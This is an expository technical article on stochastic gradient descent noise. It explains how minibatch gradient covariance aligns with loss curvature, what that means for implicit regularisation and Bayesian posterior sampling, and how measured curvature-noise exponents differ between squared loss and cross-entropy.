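# Anisotropic gradient noise in stochastic gradient descent: implicit regularisation and posterior sampling

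## Stochastic gradient descent and the noise from minibatches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model to data through many small corrections, each computed from a random handful of examples, called a minibatch, instead of the whole data set. It descends from a 1951 procedure by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. SGD and its variants, such as Adam, train practically all neural networks today. Minibatches save computation, since a full pass over a million images for every small correction would be far too slow, but they make every correction slightly wrong.

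These errors are much larger in some directions than in others. Researchers study them because they may influence which of many possible solutions training reaches, and so how well the model does on unseen data. Researchers also study them because they keep the parameters moving after the loss has stopped falling, so the values the parameters take might be treated as samples from a probability distribution.

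### The update and its error

A model has parameters $\theta$, a list of numbers that runs to millions or more in a neural network. For each of the $N$ training examples, a function $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $i$, for instance the squared difference between prediction and target. The training loss is the average:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

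The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of $L$ with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. SGD does the same with a cheaper gradient, the average over a minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ random examples:

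$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\, g_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in \mathcal{B}_t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Averaged over all the minibatches one could have drawn, $g_t$ equals the full gradient. So $g_t=\nabla L(\theta_t)+\varepsilon_t$, where the gradient noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero. Its size depends on how much the examples disagree about which way to go, and the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients measures that disagreement:

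$$C(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}.$$

Averaging $B$ independent draws gives minibatch noise with covariance $C/B$. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also covers minibatches drawn without replacement, for which $C/B$ is multiplied by $(N-B)/(N-1)$. This factor is 0.997 for a batch of 128 from 50,000 examples, and most theory ignores it.

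Shuffling has a larger effect. Practitioners mostly shuffle the data once per epoch (a full pass through the training set) and cut it into disjoint batches, the scheme that *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) analyses. Together, an epoch's batches make up the whole training set, so their gradient errors would cancel exactly if the parameters stayed fixed. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) showed that, to first order in $\eta$, an epoch of SGD with shuffling is one large, noise-free step of gradient descent. Much of the theory of SGD noise assumes independent draws instead, which is a reason for some caution about it.

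For a model with two parameters, the covariance matrix describes the cloud of points we would get by drawing a thousand minibatches at a fixed $\theta$ and plotting the error in each gradient. The noise is isotropic if the cloud is round, meaning that the errors are equally large in every direction, and anisotropic if the cloud is, say, long, thin and slanted. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the errors along its axis. Eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give a cloud ten times as long as it is wide. Quadrupling the batch size halves the cloud's width in every direction without changing its shape.

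In a neural network, minibatch gradients scatter around the full gradient in a space with millions of dimensions. The scatter is very small in most directions, and the directions in which it is largest are mostly those in which the loss curves most steeply.

The strength of the noise depends on the learning rate as well as the batch size. Each step moves the parameters by an error of covariance $\eta^2 C/B$. With a smaller $\eta$, covering the same ground takes more steps, in proportion to $1/\eta$, so the accumulated covariance goes as $\eta/B$. This ratio is the noise scale. For small $\eta$ one can replace the discrete updates by a stochastic differential equation,

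$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

in which $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn that the simple $\eta/B$ rule leaves out momentum (the common practice of carrying over part of the previous step) and fails at large batch sizes.

The matrix $C$ also changes as the parameters move. Ziyin and colleagues point to the extreme case in which a model with a non-negative loss fits every training example perfectly. Each $\ell_i$ is then at its minimum, so every single-example gradient is zero and the noise vanishes.

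### Curvature, and why there are many minima

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement $\delta$

$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

Moving a distance $d$ along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. The minimum is sharp along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and flat along those with small ones.

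To compare minima, researchers summarise the millions of eigenvalues at each one with a single number, which may be the largest eigenvalue, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) or the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). These measures can rank the same minima differently. Suppose one minimum has a single eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, and another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero. The first is ten times sharper by the largest eigenvalue and ten times flatter by the trace, and the two are equally sharp by the Frobenius norm.

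Huang and Deng describe how the Hessian of a trained network tends to have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, so the loss is steep in a few directions and almost level in the rest. They also repeat a well-known objection to measuring sharpness by curvature. In a network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), one can multiply the weights going into a unit by a positive factor and divide the weights going out by the same factor. The network still computes the same function, but the curvature can change as much as one likes. So the sharpness of a minimum, measured in the raw parameters, cannot by itself determine how well the model does on new data.

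Large networks have many minima for the same reason that a flexible curve can pass through a few points in many ways. Fitting a polynomial with fifty coefficients to ten data points leaves forty degrees of freedom, so a forty-dimensional family of curves has zero training loss. These curves can differ widely between the data points. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit its data is similar, though its equations are not linear. According to Huang and Deng, its minima typically form connected sets, so a path of near-zero loss joins one good solution to another. Some of this freedom, such as rescaling a unit or swapping two hidden units, doesn't change the function, but the rest changes the predictions on new inputs.

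When several solutions have the same training loss, the starting point and the training algorithm determine which one training reaches. A preference that comes from the algorithm, with no corresponding term in the loss, is called implicit regularisation. The main question about minibatch noise in optimisation is whether it steers training towards solutions that generalise, meaning those that also do well on new data.

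### The large-batch observation

Much of the interest in that question goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Practitioners wanted larger batches because many processors can share the work, but had noticed that the resulting models did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data with a batch of 256 and with a batch of 10% of the training set, from five random starting points each, until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Test accuracy was lower with the large batch on all six networks. The difference was 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits and 5.3 points (63.1% against 57.8%) for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

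They then measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss, which tracks the largest Hessian eigenvalue when the box is small enough. The large-batch solutions scored far higher, for example 707 against 29 for one shallow network. Their explanation was that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough to stay in, while large batches produce too little noise for the parameters to escape the basin they start in.

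The experiment shows that sharpness and poor test accuracy went together, but not that one caused the other. The researchers also tried remedies such as data augmentation, which narrowed the accuracy gap but left the minima relatively sharp. This counts somewhat against a causal explanation. The main runs used Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, so they are not a clean test of plain SGD, although large-batch runs with SGD and other optimisers gave similar results.

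In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) then argued that the cause was the number of updates. With a fixed number of epochs, a batch 32 times larger means 32 times fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 (a ten-class set of similar photographs), their 44-layer network reached 92.8% with a batch of 128 and 86.1% with a batch of 4,096. Raising the learning rate by the square root of the batch ratio increased the large-batch figure to 89.3%. Changing how the network normalises its activations raised it further to 90.5%, and also training for as many steps as the small-batch run raised it to 93.1%, which closed the gap.

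This is good evidence that large batches are not inherently harmful. It is much weaker evidence against a role for noise, because the square-root rule keeps $\eta^2C/B$, the covariance of each update, the same as in the small-batch run. With equal numbers of steps, the repaired run had about as much total noise as the run it was matching. The same caveat applies to a later result. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. The method raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, and so keeps $\eta/B$ fixed. These results don't show whether the benefit comes from the noise or from the larger steps, or whether the shape of the noise matters or only its strength.

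### Posteriors and Langevin dynamics

Ordinary training returns a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian statistics keeps a whole distribution over them. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what one believes about the parameters before seeing any data, for example that the weights are probably small. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid\theta),$$

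and it gives more probability to settings that were plausible beforehand and that make the observed data likely. To predict, one averages the predictions of many settings drawn from the posterior. Where those settings disagree, the data have not settled the answer, and the spread of their predictions is an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

The posterior has a simple relation to the training loss. If $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of $p(x_i\mid\theta)$, as it is for the usual classification loss, the product above equals $\exp(-N L(\theta))$. With a flat prior the posterior is then proportional to

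$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L(\theta)}{T}\right),\qquad T=\frac1N,$$

and a prior that is not flat adds the term $-\tfrac1N\log p(\theta)$ to the loss. Physicists know this as the Gibbs form, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature $T$. A high temperature spreads the distribution widely, and a low one concentrates it at the bottom of the deepest or broadest valleys.

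Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples from such a distribution. It is gradient descent plus isotropic Gaussian noise of a particular size:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The gradient moves the parameters downhill and the noise scatters them. After enough steps these effects balance, and the parameters settle into a stationary distribution, one that further steps leave unchanged. For small $\eta$ its density is very nearly proportional to $\exp(-L/T)$. In a one-parameter bowl $L=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ this is a Gaussian with variance $T/\lambda$, which is wider when the bowl is flatter.

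SGD already resembles Langevin dynamics, with minibatch noise in place of the injected noise. If $C$ were the same multiple $c$ of the identity matrix everywhere, one could equate the two noise variances, $\eta^2c/B=2\eta T$, and conclude that SGD samples from the Gibbs distribution at temperature $T=\eta c/2B$. But as Huang and Deng stress, that conclusion requires isotropic and constant noise, and minibatch noise is neither. The other main question about minibatch noise is whether SGD's iterates can still approximate samples from a posterior, perhaps after some correction.

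The earliest proposal to sample with minibatches took a different route, adding noise that came to outweigh the minibatch noise. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced SGLD to make Bayesian methods practical for large data sets, because standard sampling algorithms needed a full pass through the data at every iteration. SGLD uses minibatch gradients, adds Gaussian noise as in Langevin dynamics, and shrinks the step size towards zero. The injected noise has variance proportional to the step size, and the minibatch error has variance proportional to the step size squared, so the injected noise dominates as the step size shrinks. A run therefore begins close to SGD and turns into Langevin dynamics without any change to the update rule.

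On a toy problem with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks, the samples closely matched the true posterior after 10,000 passes through the data. Welling and Teh acknowledged that the sampler explores more slowly as the step size shrinks. Keeping the step size fixed avoids this slowdown but leaves a bias from the minibatch noise.

### Notation

Notation varies between papers. Ziyin and colleagues include the factor $1/B$ in $C$. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also include it but call the result $\Sigma$, which others use for the spread of the parameters. The table gives each symbol one meaning and includes a few related terms.

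| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$, $B$ | Number of training examples; number in a minibatch |
| $\eta$, $\eta/B$ | Learning rate; noise scale |
| $C$ | Covariance of single-example gradients, so that minibatch noise has covariance $C/B$ |
| $H$ | Hessian of the training loss |
| $G$ | Gauss–Newton matrix: the average outer product of the gradients of the model's output. It equals $H$ at a zero-error minimum under squared loss |
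| Empirical Fisher matrix | Average outer product of the per-example loss gradients, with the labels in the data. It equals $C+\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$, and so coincides with $C$ at a minimum |
| $\Sigma$ | Iterate covariance: the covariance of the parameters, not of the gradients, under the stationary distribution |
| Preconditioner | A matrix that multiplies the gradient, so that steps differ in size between directions |
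| Label noise | Random error in the training targets, either already in the data or added on purpose during training |

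## Why the noise is stronger in some directions than in others

An example's loss gradient depends on how wrong the model is about that example and how sensitive its prediction is to each parameter. The curvature of the loss depends on the same sensitivities, so noise and curvature tend to be large in the same directions. For squared loss, a short calculation shows how close the relation is.

### The calculation for squared loss

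Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the model's output on example $i$, $y_i$ for the target and $e_i=f_i-y_i$ for the error, and let the loss be $\ell_i=\tfrac12e_i^2$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\ell_i=e_i\,\nabla f_i,$$

so each example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the output. Putting this into the definition of $C$ gives

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i^2\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}.$$

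The Gauss–Newton matrix $G=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$ is the same average without the factor $e_i^2$. Getting from $C$ to $G$ takes two approximations. One is to drop $\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$. Near a minimum the single-example gradients point in conflicting directions and mostly cancel, so their average is small compared with a typical one. The other is to treat the size of the errors as unrelated to the output gradients, so that the average of $e_i^2\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$ is roughly the average of $e_i^2$ times the average of $\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$. The average of $e_i^2$ is $2L$, so

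$$C\approx 2L\,G.$$

Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, credit this formula to Takashi Mori and colleagues and treat it as a heuristic because it does not accurately describe the whole matrix.

To bring in the Hessian, differentiate $\nabla L$ once more:

$$H=G+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i\,\nabla^2 f_i.$$

The extra term is small when the errors are small, and zero wherever the output is linear in the parameters. So $C\approx 2L\,H$ in regions of low loss.

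If the approximations are good, the noise weakens as the loss falls, and at any given loss it is strongest in the directions of highest curvature. The variance of the single-example gradients along a unit vector $v$ is $v^{\top}Cv\approx2L\,v^{\top}Gv$, so a direction with a hundred times the curvature has a hundred times the noise variance. In networks, the noise should be very uneven across directions. Zhu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters on pictures of clothing and found that the 140th largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 1% of the largest. If the noise variance were proportional to the curvature in that network, only about one direction in eighty would have more than 1% of the peak noise variance.

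The dependence on the loss also means that noise persists only where something stops the model from fitting its data exactly, such as random errors in the labels. Ziyin and colleagues analysed another case, weight decay, which is a penalty on the size of the weights. In linear regression with clean labels, the penalty pulls the solution away from the one with zero error, so the errors and the noise remain. The average data gradient at this solution isn't zero either, because it has to balance the penalty, and this adds some noise along one direction.

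### A regression with two inputs

A small linear model, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, shows how well the approximation works. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.04. The labels are a fixed linear function of the inputs plus random noise of variance 0.25, the loss is half the squared error, and the data are unlimited.

The gradient of the output is $x$, so $H=G=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.04)$ for every setting of the weights. At the minimum, the model's errors are pure label noise, with variance 0.25 and independent of the inputs, so both approximations are exact and $C=0.25\,H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$. Single-example gradients have a standard deviation of 1 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. A minibatch of 25 would reduce these to 0.2 and 0.02.

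Away from the minimum the errors do depend on the inputs. For this case there is an exact formula,

$$C=\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}+2L\,G,$$

which Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, proved for Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and any model whose output is linear in the input, however the parameters enter. They stated it for clean labels. Independent label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2G$ to $C$, and the formula already counts this because the label noise raises $2L$ by $\sigma^2$. Ziyin and colleagues derived the same three contributions for linear regression, averaged over the fluctuations of the weights.

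| Weights | $L$ | $2L\,G$ | $\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the minimum | 0.125 | diag(1, 0.01) | 0 | diag(1, 0.01) |
| First weight off by 1 | 2.125 | diag(17, 0.17) | diag(16, 0) | diag(33, 0.17) |
| Second weight off by 1 | 0.145 | diag(1.16, 0.0116) | diag(0, 0.0016) | diag(1.16, 0.0132) |

Moving the first weight by 1 multiplies the noise variance along it by 33, while moving the second by the same amount barely changes the noise. In the second row, the approximation $2L\,G$ is right along the flat direction but too low by almost half along the steep one, because the errors are now correlated with the output gradients. With the first weight off by 1, the error is $x_1$ minus the label noise, so an example with a large $x_1$ has both a large error and a large output gradient. This correlation adds $2\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$ to the average of $\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\top}$,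 and subtracting the mean gradient removes only half of this term.

The formula gives the right overall pattern here, but its worst entry is off by a factor of about two. Real networks have no exact formula to compare with, so the comparison requires measurements.

### How well the noise lines up in networks

Wu and colleagues summarised the agreement between $C$ and $2L\,G$ in one number, the alignment factor

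$$\mu(\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C\,G)}{2L\,\|G\|_F^2},$$

where $\|G\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. If $C=2L\,G$ exactly then $\mu=1$. The choice of $\mathrm{Tr}(CG)$ comes from asking how much the noise raises the loss. A step with gradient error $\varepsilon$ displaces the parameters by $\eta\varepsilon$, which raises the expected loss by $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon]=\tfrac{\eta^2}{2B}\mathrm{Tr}(CH)$. So $\mu$ measures the part of the noise that matters for the loss, and it can be near 1 even when $C$ and $2L\,G$ differ a lot elsewhere. It also depends only on variances, so it doesn't matter here whether the noise is Gaussian.

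The factor $\mu$ is the product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between $C$ and $G$, treating each matrix as a list of numbers, and it measures whether the noise has the right shape. The ratio $\beta=\|C\|_F/(2L\|G\|_F)$ measures whether the noise has the right strength. In the second row of the table, $\mu$ is 1.94. It differs from 1 almost entirely because of $\beta$, since $\alpha$ is practically 1.

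Wu and colleagues wanted a lower bound on $\mu$ because it limits how sharp a minimum SGD can stay at. The exact formula above gives $\mu\ge1$ at every point in parameter space for models that are linear in the input, including deep networks with no nonlinearities. They also proved a bound for random feature models, in which the hidden layer stays at its random starting values and SGD trains only the output weights. For ReLU features in $d$ input dimensions, $\mu$ is at least of order $1/d$, given on the order of $d^5$ examples and at least as many features as examples.

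The idea behind the random-feature proof is useful more generally. Define $\chi_i=\nabla f_i^{\top}G\,\nabla f_i$, which is the squared length of example $i$'s output gradient with extra weight on the high-curvature directions. Ignoring the $\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$ term, a short calculation gives

$$\mu\approx\frac{\sum_i\ell_i\,\chi_i}{\sum_i\ell_i}\Big/\;\overline{\chi},$$

where $\overline{\chi}$ is the plain average of the $\chi_i$. So $\mu$ compares the average of $\chi_i$ weighted by each example's share of the loss with the unweighted average. If all the $\chi_i$ are similar, $\mu$ is near 1 no matter how unevenly the loss is spread over the examples. This is much weaker than the original assumption. One could also get alignment by assuming that all the errors are about the same size, but Wu and colleagues found that this never holds in practice.

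Their measurements on small models agree well with the theory. When they trained a small convolutional network to sort 1,000 handwritten digits into two groups, $\mu$ went only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they increased the number of parameters more than a hundredfold. $\alpha$ stayed close to 1 throughout training, both for this network and for the three other kinds of model they tried.

Larger networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 set of photographs gave lower values of $\mu$. For VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, $\alpha$ was still close to 1 but $\mu$ was only around 0.1. For several ResNets, which are deep networks with shortcut connections between layers, $\mu$ was around 0.01. Wu and colleagues estimated these figures from 50 random examples at a time, so they are rough, but ordinary estimation error would not put $\mu$ a factor of 100 below 1. Restricting the data to two of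 the ten classes brought $\mu$ up to about 0.1 for all of these networks.

In realistic networks, $2L\,G$ is therefore a poor estimate of the strength of the noise, even where it matches the shape well. The weighted average suggests a reason in the one-output case. If $\mu$ is 0.01, most of the remaining loss comes from examples whose output gradients are unusually small in the directions that matter. The noise still concentrates in high-curvature directions. Wu and colleagues needed only that $\mu$ be positive and not shrink as the network grows, and they saw no clear dependence of $\mu$ on network size.

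A single number can also hide a lot. The sharpest directions dominate $\mathrm{Tr}(CG)$, so $\mu$ could be near 1 while the noise in the flat directions bore no relation to the curvature there. Wang and Wu therefore looked at one direction at a time, using the ratio

$$r(v)=\frac{v^{\top}F\,v}{2L\;v^{\top}G\,v},$$

in which $F=C+\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$ is the empirical Fisher matrix. A ratio that is the same for all $v$ would mean that the noise is proportional to curvature in every direction.

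For Gaussian inputs and models linear in the input, they proved that with on the order of $d^2$ examples, $r(v)$ stays between two constants for all directions and all parameter settings at once, whatever the number of parameters. For a plain linear model and a fixed list of directions, on the order of $d\log d$ examples are enough. The upper constant in their theorems tends to 2 as the sample grows, which looks too low. The fourth moment of a Gaussian allows a ratio of up to 3, and in the regression above, with the first weight off by 1, the ratio along that weight is $49/17$, or about 2.9. The ratio is still bounded after this correction.

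For nonlinear networks the guarantee covers only $\mu$, redefined with $F$ in place of $C$, and only two-layer networks in which SGD trains just the first layer. It also depends on the slope of the activation function. If the slope is always between 0.1 and 1, as in one version of the "leaky" ReLU, the theorem allows $\mu$ to be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 100. This range doesn't depend on the width of the network, which is a substantive result, but it is too wide to tell us much about the actual value of $\mu$.

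The experiments cover cases that the theorems do not. In linear regression with 10,000 input dimensions and far fewer examples than the theory requires, $r(v)$ was close to 1 along all the Hessian's eigenvectors. It fluctuated more in two four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 but stayed within a limited range. In ResNet-38 and VGG-13, the noise still fell off with the curvature, but the ratio between them was much larger than in the small networks, so the noise followed the curvature more loosely.

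### The argument from the Fisher matrix, and why it fails for classifiers

All of this concerns squared loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For this loss, many papers have relied on an older argument that $C$ equals $H$.

The argument comes from classical statistics. Suppose $\ell=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ and differentiate twice:

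$$\nabla^2\ell=\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2p_\theta}{p_\theta}.$$

When we average over labels drawn from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$, the last term becomes $\sum_y\nabla^2p_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is the second derivative of a sum that always equals 1, so it vanishes. The Fisher matrix, which is the average of $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}$, therefore equals the Hessian, which is the average of $\nabla^2\ell$. If the real labels follow the model's distribution at some true parameter $\theta^*$, the same identity holds for the data. Zhu and colleagues use this identity to relate $C$ to the Hessian approximately. Late in training, $C$ is close to the empirical Fisher matrix. With enough data, the empirical Fisher matrix near $\theta^*$ is close to the true one, which equals the Hessian.

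In the regression example, $C$ and $H$ differ because the model has the wrong noise variance. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1, but the label noise has variance 0.25, so $C = 0.25\,H$. If the label noise had variance 1, $C$ and $H$ would be equal.

The problem is worse for trained classifiers, as Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) explain in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. Each training image has one fixed label, so the labels follow the model's distribution only if the model gives that label probability exactly 1 on every image. The usual softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, cannot reach 1 with finite weights.

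Two classes are enough to show the size of the effect. Suppose the model gives the wrong class a probability $q$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size $q$, so this example contributes $q^2$ to the noise, while the second derivative is $q(1-q)$. At $q=0.01$ these are 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the curvature is 99 times larger. If the labels were drawn at random from the model, the label would be the other class one time in a hundred, with a derivative of size 0.99, and these rare cases would raise the average squared derivative to exactly 0.0099. They don't occur when a network has fitted all its training labels. The identity is therefore a better approximation for a model that hasn't memorised its labels and whose probabilities are accurate.

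Zhu and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't need a true parameter. They considered a two-class network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and squared loss, and clipped its output to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant. Its error on every example is then at least $\delta$. They showed that near a minimum where no error exceeds $\delta+\epsilon$, the empirical Fisher matrix lies between $\delta^2H$ and $(\delta+\epsilon)^2H$. This is correct, but the clipping makes the errors nearly equal on all examples, which Wu and colleagues never saw in practice.

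Zhang and colleagues add an argument from units that $C$ can't equal $H$ times a universal constant. Doubling the loss doubles every second derivative, and therefore $H$, but it multiplies $C$ by 4 because $C$ is a product of two gradients. In the regression example, leaving out the factor of one half in the loss would change the ratio of $C$ to $H$ from 0.25 to 0.5. The argument still allows $C$ to be proportional to $H$ at a given minimum, with a constant that depends on the loss. It also allows $C\approx2L\,G$, because the factor $L$ has the missing units. The argument is weaker for cross-entropy, where the loss is a log-probability and one can't rescale it without changing the model.

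### Per-example curvature and the power law

Zhang and colleagues replace the Fisher argument with one that doesn't depend on the kind of loss. It starts from a single fully connected layer with weight matrix $W$. For one example the layer receives a vector $a$ of activities from the layer below, and for another example of the same class it receives $a+\Delta a$. Swapping the first example for the second changes the layer's output by $W\Delta a$. One could produce the same change by keeping the first example and altering the weights by some $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,a=W\Delta a$, and the smallest such alteration is

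$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

A difference between examples is thus equivalent to a small shift of the weights. Shifting the weights by $\Delta w$ (the entries of $\Delta W$ in a single vector) changes an example's gradient by about $h_p\,\Delta w$, where $h_p$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $p$ alone. So the gradients of two similar examples differ by roughly $h_p\,\Delta w$. Squaring these differences and averaging over pairs gives the noise covariance:

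$$C\approx\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[h_p^2\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}_p\big[h_p\big],$$

with $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the equivalent weight shifts. The Hessian is the mean of the per-example curvature, while the noise follows its second moment.

Deriving this formula from the differences requires several assumptions. The paired examples must have similar activities, which Zhang and colleagues arrange by matching examples of each class across two minibatches to minimise the total squared distance. The weight shifts must be about equally large in all directions and nearly unrelated from one example to the next. The gradients must also be small compared with the curvature, so the result applies to late training. A more conventional derivation expands the gradients around a minimum and gives a similar formula, but only if the model fits every example perfectly.

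The formula is consistent with the result for squared loss. Near zero error $h_p\approx\nabla f_p\nabla f_p^{\top}$, so $h_p^2\approx\|\nabla f_p\|^2\,\nabla f_p\nabla f_p^{\top}$. If the output gradients have about the same length on all examples, $C$ is proportional to $H$. Wu and colleagues used nearly the same condition on the gradient lengths.

Let $v_i$ be an eigenvector of $H$, and let $H_{ii}$ and $C_{ii}$ be the curvature and noise variance along it. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on $C_{ii}$ in two steps.

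- The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(v_i^{\top}h_pv_i)^2\le v_i^{\top}h_p^2v_i$ for every example. Averaging over examples, $C_{ii}$ is at least a constant times $H_{ii}^2$.
- If all eigenvalues of every $h_p$ lie between 0 and some $\kappa_{\max}$, then $v_i^{\top}h_p^2v_i\le\kappa_{\max}\,v_i^{\top}h_pv_i$. Averaging again, $C_{ii}$ is at most a constant times $H_{ii}$.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the points $(H_{ii},C_{ii})$ therefore lie above a line of slope 2 and below a line of slope 1. If they follow a power law $C_{ii}\propto H_{ii}^{\gamma}$ down to very small curvatures, the exponent must satisfy $1\le\gamma\le2$. The proof doesn't show that there is a power law, and over a limited range of curvatures the bounds allow exponents somewhat outside this interval. The proof also assumes that no example has negative curvature, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

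To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks with plain SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 3, 6 or 10 classes and 2,000 or 5,000 images per class. They stopped training when training accuracy reached 100% for cross-entropy or exceeded 95% for squared loss, which they applied after a softmax. In each network they chose one weight matrix of about 2,500 entries, small enough to compute $C$ and $H$ in full, and fitted a line to the logarithms of $C_{ii}$ and $H_{ii}$ over the top 200 to 1,500 eigenvectors. The table gives the range of the fitted exponent across the three class counts, with each figure averaged over four runs.

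| Data and network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

With squared loss, the exponent $\gamma$ is about 1, so the noise variance is roughly proportional to the curvature. A few values fall slightly below the theoretical minimum, which the approximations could explain. With cross-entropy, the exponent is always above 1 and usually at most about 1.4, though one setting reaches 1.51. The noise is then more concentrated in steep directions than the Fisher argument predicts. At $\gamma=1.4$, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance, rather than 100 times. The exponent doesn't depend on the loss alone, since the convolutional network on CIFAR-10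 has an exponent close to 1 even with cross-entropy.

The exponent describes only how the variances compare along the eigenvectors of $H$, and $C$ has somewhat different eigenvectors. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in two different eigendirections of $H$ was 0.066, against about 0.2 after a random rotation of $C$, so the two matrices are clearly aligned. But the standard test of whether two matrices share eigenvectors, the size of $CH-HC$, sometimes showed worse alignment than a random rotation did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test giving extra weight to correlations that involve the few sharpest directions. That seems right, but it also means that those correlations exist, and a theory that assumes $C$ and $H$ share all their eigenvectors leaves them out.

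Zhang and colleagues tested why cross-entropy differs from squared loss by altering the Hessians of individual examples. Under both losses, a single large eigenvalue dominates each example's Hessian, and shrinking all the others to almost zero hardly changed $C$ or $H$. They then set the leading eigenvalues of the high-curvature examples to their average, which lowered the exponent towards 1 for cross-entropy but changed little for squared loss. The extra steepness under cross-entropy therefore comes from a correlation, in which examples with high curvature tend to have that curvature along the directions in which the overall loss is sharp. Zhang and colleagues leave the origin of this correlation open, but the two-class calculation above suggests one possible explanation. A poorly fitted example contributes about $q$ to the curvature and $q^2$ to the noise, so directions in which such examples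 dominate would have more noise for the same curvature.

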